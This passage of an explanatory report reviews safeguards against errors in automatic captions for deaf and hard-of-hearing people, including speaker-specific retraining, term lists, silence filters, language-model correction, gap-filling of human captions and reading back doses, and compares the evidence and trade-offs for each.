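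### Retraining the recognizer for one speaker

The corrections in that trial improved only one transcript. EvolveCaptions, a system from the University of Michigan, also uses corrections to retrain the recognizer for a particular DHH speaker. It works in five steps:

1. The DHH person speaks, and the software captions their voice.
2. A hearing partner corrects wrong words or marks doubtful ones.
3. The DHH speaker accepts, changes or rejects each correction.
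4. GPT-4 writes a short sentence containing the corrected word. If the software heard "fok" for "fork", the sentence might be "She picked up the fork from the table."
5. The speaker records the sentence, and the system retrains a small version of Whisper on the new recordings.

In the trial, 12 DHH speakers each read five scripts of about 600 words, and the system retrained after each of the first four. Six hearing people shared the correcting. According to the longer paper on *EvolveCaptions*, median WER fell from 49.5% on the first script to 34.5% on the last, and WER improved for all 12 speakers. The shorter *EvolveCaptions* report gave a larger drop, from 53% to 27%.

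The gain is impressive given that the median speaker recorded only four and a half minutes of speech. Each round of retraining took less than a minute. But the captions still had about one error for every three words, far too many for a conversation about medicine. A newer, larger recognizer might start with fewer errors and gain less from retraining.

Hearing partners made about 72 edits or marks per session, or 18 per script, although a typical script had more than 200 errors. They didn't need to catch every error, because retraining on one recording could help with other words too. Because they were reading aloud, they could concentrate on the captions, whereas in a real conversation they would also have to reply.

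Some speakers found the recording tiring, and several worried that a partner might change their meaning. One said that ordinary captions sometimes replaced his words with others that fitted the context better. Speakers can reject a correction, which offers some protection as long as they can read the captions while talking. They also wanted to be able to delete their recordings, partly because someone could use them to clone their voices.

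Retraining a captioning system on a deaf or hard-of-hearing person's voice mainly helps people who are reading what that person says. A deaf employee would benefit when a deaf colleague speaks, but the retraining won't improve captions of their hearing manager.

### Supplying names and terms in advance

Many captioning services accept a list of expected names and terms. Some make the recognizer more likely to choose a listed word when it roughly matches the sound, and others give the recognizer the list as text. Durmus, Cen and colleagues (2026) tested both methods in *Contextual Earnings-22*, using 15-second clips from companies' calls with investors. The researchers work for Argmax, which supplied one of the six systems tested.

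All six systems recognized the listed names better when given the list. Word error rate (WER), which gives names no extra weight, changed less, and it got worse for OpenAI's service.

The lists also caused new errors, including these four.

| System | Caption without the list | Caption with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Argmax | "good morning Yoran" (the speaker said "Johan") | "good morning Julien" |
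| OpenAI | Most of an announcement introducing the next caller | Only the opening thanks |
| OpenAI | English | Swedish |
| Whisper (free version) | "SIFI" for the company name "Sify" | "Sify" more than a dozen times in a row |

The first of these is the most likely to mislead. Julien was another person on the call, so a reader would have no reason to doubt the caption, whereas "Yoran" looks like a misheard name.

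Including names that nobody says in a clip on a recognizer's list makes this kind of error more likely. Most systems did better with a list of only the names in the clip than with every name from the hour-long call. *How to Recognize New Words* (2026) compared recognizers with up to 250 irrelevant words added to their lists. For one model, relevant lists cut errors on the listed words by 37–70%. A second model was more accurate on those words but was affected more by the irrelevant ones, which raised its errors on unlisted words by up to 55%. A clinic should therefore list only the drugs a patient takes rather than every drug in the pharmacy.

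A written description of the conversation may help less than a word list. In *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026) tested prompts containing names, short biographies and local vocabulary on 10.6 hours of old interview cassettes from Alaska. They found no detectable change in overall WER for either OpenAI's or Google's model, though recognition of complete listed phrases improved slightly. The choice of system mattered much more, with a median difference of almost 18 percentage points.

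These tests used recordings. *Contextual Biasing for Streaming ASR via CTC-based Word Spotting* (2026) describes combining word lists with live recognition as an ongoing challenge, so the gains may be smaller in live captions.

### Removing silence before the software can fill it

To stop a recognizer from hallucinating text during silence, developers can run a speech detector first, or afterwards delete repetitions and phrases that the recognizer is known to invent.

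Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) compared these methods in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*. They took speech that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before or after it.

| Safeguard | Transcripts with detected hallucinations | WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| WebRTC speech detector | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Silero speech detector | 0.2% | 8.0% |
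| Deleting repetitions and known phrases | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Silero and deletion together | 0.0% | 6.5% |

The two zeros mean little, because the researchers detected hallucinations by looking for repetitions and for phrases on the same list they used for deletion. WER is better evidence. It varied with the choice of detector, and even the best combination left errors.

The phrase list also omits "thank you," which made up about a quarter of the invented text in an earlier part of the study. The researchers left it out because people often say it, but an invented "thank you" would be one of the hardest hallucinations to notice in a conversation.

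A strict filter can delete real speech, as Silero did with whispered messages in Mansoor and colleagues' tests. Training the recognizer to stay quiet carries the same risk. The quietest model Zolkepli tested recovered only 41% of genuinely spoken phrases, compared with 70% for OpenAI's large-v3.

An app could reduce the harm by showing when the filter has removed sound. The message "Sound detected, no words recognized" would give a deaf patient a reason to look up and check whether the doctor is whispering.

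### Showing speakers the captions

A speaker who can see the captions can correct a wrong number without waiting for a question. This reduced mistakes in the driver's license experiment by Kang and colleagues, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives averages of 3.6 mistakes without the captions and 1.5 with them, a difference of 2.1, but reports the reduction as 1.15.

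Participants rated their workload higher when they could see the captions (29 out of 100, compared with 18). Those who saw the captions in the first task made fewer mistakes in the second, when they couldn't see the captions. They may have learned to speak in a way that suited the software, or just got better at the task. If they did learn from the captions, a short practice session could help hearing colleagues who don't want to watch a screen in every meeting.

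Some participants in the experiment couldn't tell whose words they were reading, because the app didn't separate the speakers. In a video meeting, software can label each person's words by the account they came from, but this fails when several people share a microphone. The software must then tell them apart by voice. In the VibeVoice tests, a little extra delay made this more accurate.

A wrong speaker label can be worse than none. In the earlier example of the meeting about canceling an order, a reader who sees two unlabeled answers knows to ask who gave each one, but if the software swaps the manager's and trainee's labels, the reader may cancel the order. In one of the clips that Durmus and colleagues published, Deepgram's text included the label "SMITH" just before a caller named Julien Quenouille spoke.

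Cochran and colleagues found that naming the speakers in a prompt led the software to produce named labels. Names make labels more useful, but they also make mistakes more convincing, because a reader who might question "Speaker 2" would probably believe a colleague's name. A better test would have deaf and hard-of-hearing readers identify who made each decision in a meeting, using captions with correct labels, wrong labels and no labels.

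### When a language model rewrites the captions

Developers can use a language model to correct captions. The simplest systems give the model only the text, without the audio, so it has to infer from context what was said. It could easily correct "Your prescription is red tea" to "Your prescription is ready". But if a caption reads "Take fifth teen milligrams", the model may write "fifteen" or "fifty". If it writes "fifty", the reader would believe the wrong dose, though they would have questioned the original caption.

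In *Empowering the Deaf and Hard of Hearing Community* (2024), GPT-3.5 cut the word error rate of video captions from 23.1% to 9.8%.

But WER can fall while captions become more misleading. In the earlier ten-minute talk, three of the 150 errors were invisible. Suppose a language model corrects 98 of the 147 visible errors and turns another seven into sensible but wrong text. The captions now have 42 visible errors and ten invisible ones, so WER has fallen from 10% to about 3.5% while the number of invisible errors has more than tripled. These repair rates are invented, but they show why a test should count invisible errors as well as measure WER.

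Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *AI_LectureNote*, tested a student-built tool that rewrites transcripts of medical lectures given in Korean with many English terms. The original transcripts often spelled those terms in Korean letters. The rewritten ones were much easier to study from, but the meaning had changed in 34 of 282 sentences in one set and 36 in the other.

The researchers also checked 101 sentences containing words such as "hypo-" (too low) and "hyper-" (too high), where a small mistake can reverse the meaning.

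| Source of the transcript | Wrong or missing before rewriting | Wrong or missing after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Whisper service | 7 | 11 |
| OpenAI's gpt-4o-transcribe | 11 | 13 |

The increase came mostly from omissions. Every failure before rewriting was a wrong word, but afterwards three or four in each set were missing words, which a student is even less likely to notice. The study covered only four short lectures, and one author did all the grading. It also didn't count other changes of meaning in the original transcripts, so the recognizer probably caused some of the 34 and 36 changes.

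Language models can also damage captions that were already right. Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*, trained a model to correct transcripts of people with Parkinson's disease. On a different collection of speech, from people with conditions such as cerebral palsy, its corrections raised the word error rate from 10.8% to 20.0%. In one sentence, it replaced "teased" with the more common word "asked", and because the result was grammatical, a reader wouldn't have suspected an error.

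Giving the model the recognizer's confidence scores prevented most of this damage, and WER on the second collection fell slightly, to 10.6%. But the model still damaged 12% of the less certain transcripts of commands and spontaneous speech, while improving 24% of them.

Other developers limit what the model may change. *Towards Robust Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps high-confidence passages and rewrites only doubtful ones, using several candidate transcripts. It reduced WER by 14.5% and improved scores for meaning. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) describes a system that keeps the original text if the correction fails a check. This can stop obvious failures, such as a blank line or "Sorry, i can't answer this question" in place of a caption.

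The system in *RECOVER* (2026) can insert only names and phrases from a supplied list, and only if their spelling is similar enough to the words they replace. This lets it change "citeva" to the company name "Cytiva" but stops it from changing "star" to "Cytiva". Some dangerous mix-ups would still pass. Hydralazine lowers blood pressure and hydroxyzine treats allergies and anxiety, but their names differ by only three of their 11 letters. If both were on the list, the spelling check wouldn't stop the system from replacing one with the other.

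### Filling the gaps in human captions

*CARTGPT* (Wu, Kleiver and Jain, 2025) uses a language model to improve human CART captions. Captioners write "[inaudible]" or a question mark where they miss something. The system finds the matching passage in an automatic transcript and prompts GPT-4 to fill the gap, using the automatic text and the surrounding human captions. It then undoes any other changes GPT-4 made.

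Researchers used 39.7 hours of speech with added background noise, including medical interviews and computer science lectures, to test a system that combines human captions with those from Whisper, a speech recognition model. Human captions alone got 83.4% of words right, Whisper alone got 71.7%, and the combined system got 89.0%. Correcting the captions added only 0.3 to 0.4 seconds of delay. In a separate test, 16 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants rated the corrected captions easier to understand than ordinary human captioning (CART), with scores of 4.4 and 3.7 respectively.

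However, about 6% of the corrected passages contained something with no basis in the speech. A patient who sees "[inaudible]" in a doctor's instructions knows to ask what the doctor said. If the system fills that gap with a fluent guess, the patient doesn't know that anything was missed. The higher comprehension ratings don't rule out this problem.

Participants wanted to see which words the system had changed and to be able to switch back to the original captions. Marking doubtful words annoyed readers in earlier experiments, but those captions had many more errors. Marking only the filled gaps might be less distracting and would preserve the captioner's warning.

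### Reading back and writing down

Some safeguards don't need better software. A caption user can read a number back to a pharmacist, as in "Fifty, five zero?", so the pharmacist can check it. Saying the digits separately helps because "five zero" and "one five" sound less alike than "fifty" and "fifteen".

The possible benefit of reading back is large. At the best system's error rate for amounts of money in the Spanish phone test, 500 amounts would contain about 14 errors. If reading back caught nine in ten, one or two would remain. The nine in ten is a guess, since direct tests of reading back with captions are hard to find. The license experiment didn't separately test repeating details or spelling them out.

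A patient who repeats an instruction back can find out that the captions dropped a "not", but can't detect a whole sentence that was left out this way. For example, a patient who missed the warning about driving after a sedative won't mention driving. If the patient asks an open question, such as "Is there anything I shouldn't do today?", the nurse has a reason to repeat the warning.

Written confirmation can catch omissions too, because the nurse doesn't rely on the captions when writing down what the patient needs to know. It takes longer, and the nurse can still make a mistake or leave something out. A patient who uses sign language and finds written English difficult may need an interpreter to go through the note.

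### Booking a human captioner

A human captioner may be worth the cost and the wait for a conversation such as consent to surgery. In the CARTGPT tests, human captions of noisy speech were more accurate than Whisper's, though newer recognizers might narrow that gap. Human captioners can also mark where they missed words, which software often doesn't do.

Human captions aren't always safer than automatic ones. In tests that ClearCaptions paid for, human-assisted phone captions had more errors that changed the meaning than captions from the company's software. A patient with a human captioner should still read back any dose they are given.

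### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Failure it targets | Evidence | Delay added | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live correction by volunteers | Wrong or missing words | WER fell from 9.3% to 6.2% on one video | Time to each correction not reported | Three hearing editors |
| Retraining for one speaker | Poor captions of a DHH person's speech | Median WER fell from 49.5% to 34.5% on scripted readings | None during speech, but recording takes time | The DHH speaker and a hearing partner |
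| List of names and terms | Misheard names | Six systems improved on listed names, with some new errors | Probably little | Whoever prepares the list |
| Silence filter | Invented text | Strong results on recordings, but a risk of losing quiet speech | Probably little | The developer |
| Captions visible to the speaker | Errors the speaker can spot | Fewer mistakes in a task with 20 hearing people | About 30 seconds in a seven-minute task | The speaker |
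| Speaker labels | Words credited to the wrong person | Little testing with readers | A fraction of a second if based on voice | The software |
| Marking doubtful words | Wrong words the reader might believe | About half of wrong words got a mark, and most readers preferred plain captions | None if scores are ready | The reader |
| Rewriting by a language model | Garbled text | WER fell in some tests and nearly doubled in another | Longer if it waits for a full sentence | The software |
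| Filling gaps in human captions | Words the captioner missed | Accuracy rose from 83.4% to 89.0%, with baseless text in 6% of corrections | 0.3–0.4 seconds | The captioner and the software |
| Reading back | Wrong details and reversed instructions | No direct trial | A few seconds per detail | The reader and the speaker |
| Written confirmation | Wrong or missing details | No direct trial with captions | Seconds to minutes | The speaker |
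| Human captioner | Speech that software handles badly | Better than Whisper in noise, but mixed results on phone calls | Usually several seconds | The captioner and whoever books them |

Combining safeguards works best when they fail for different reasons. A word list and a language model both favor words that fit the context, so they may make the same mistake. If a clinic's word list includes both hydralazine and hydroxyzine, the recognizer could output the wrong one and the language model could leave it uncorrected because it fits the sentence. A pharmacist who hears the patient read the name back can catch the error because they know which drug is in the bag.
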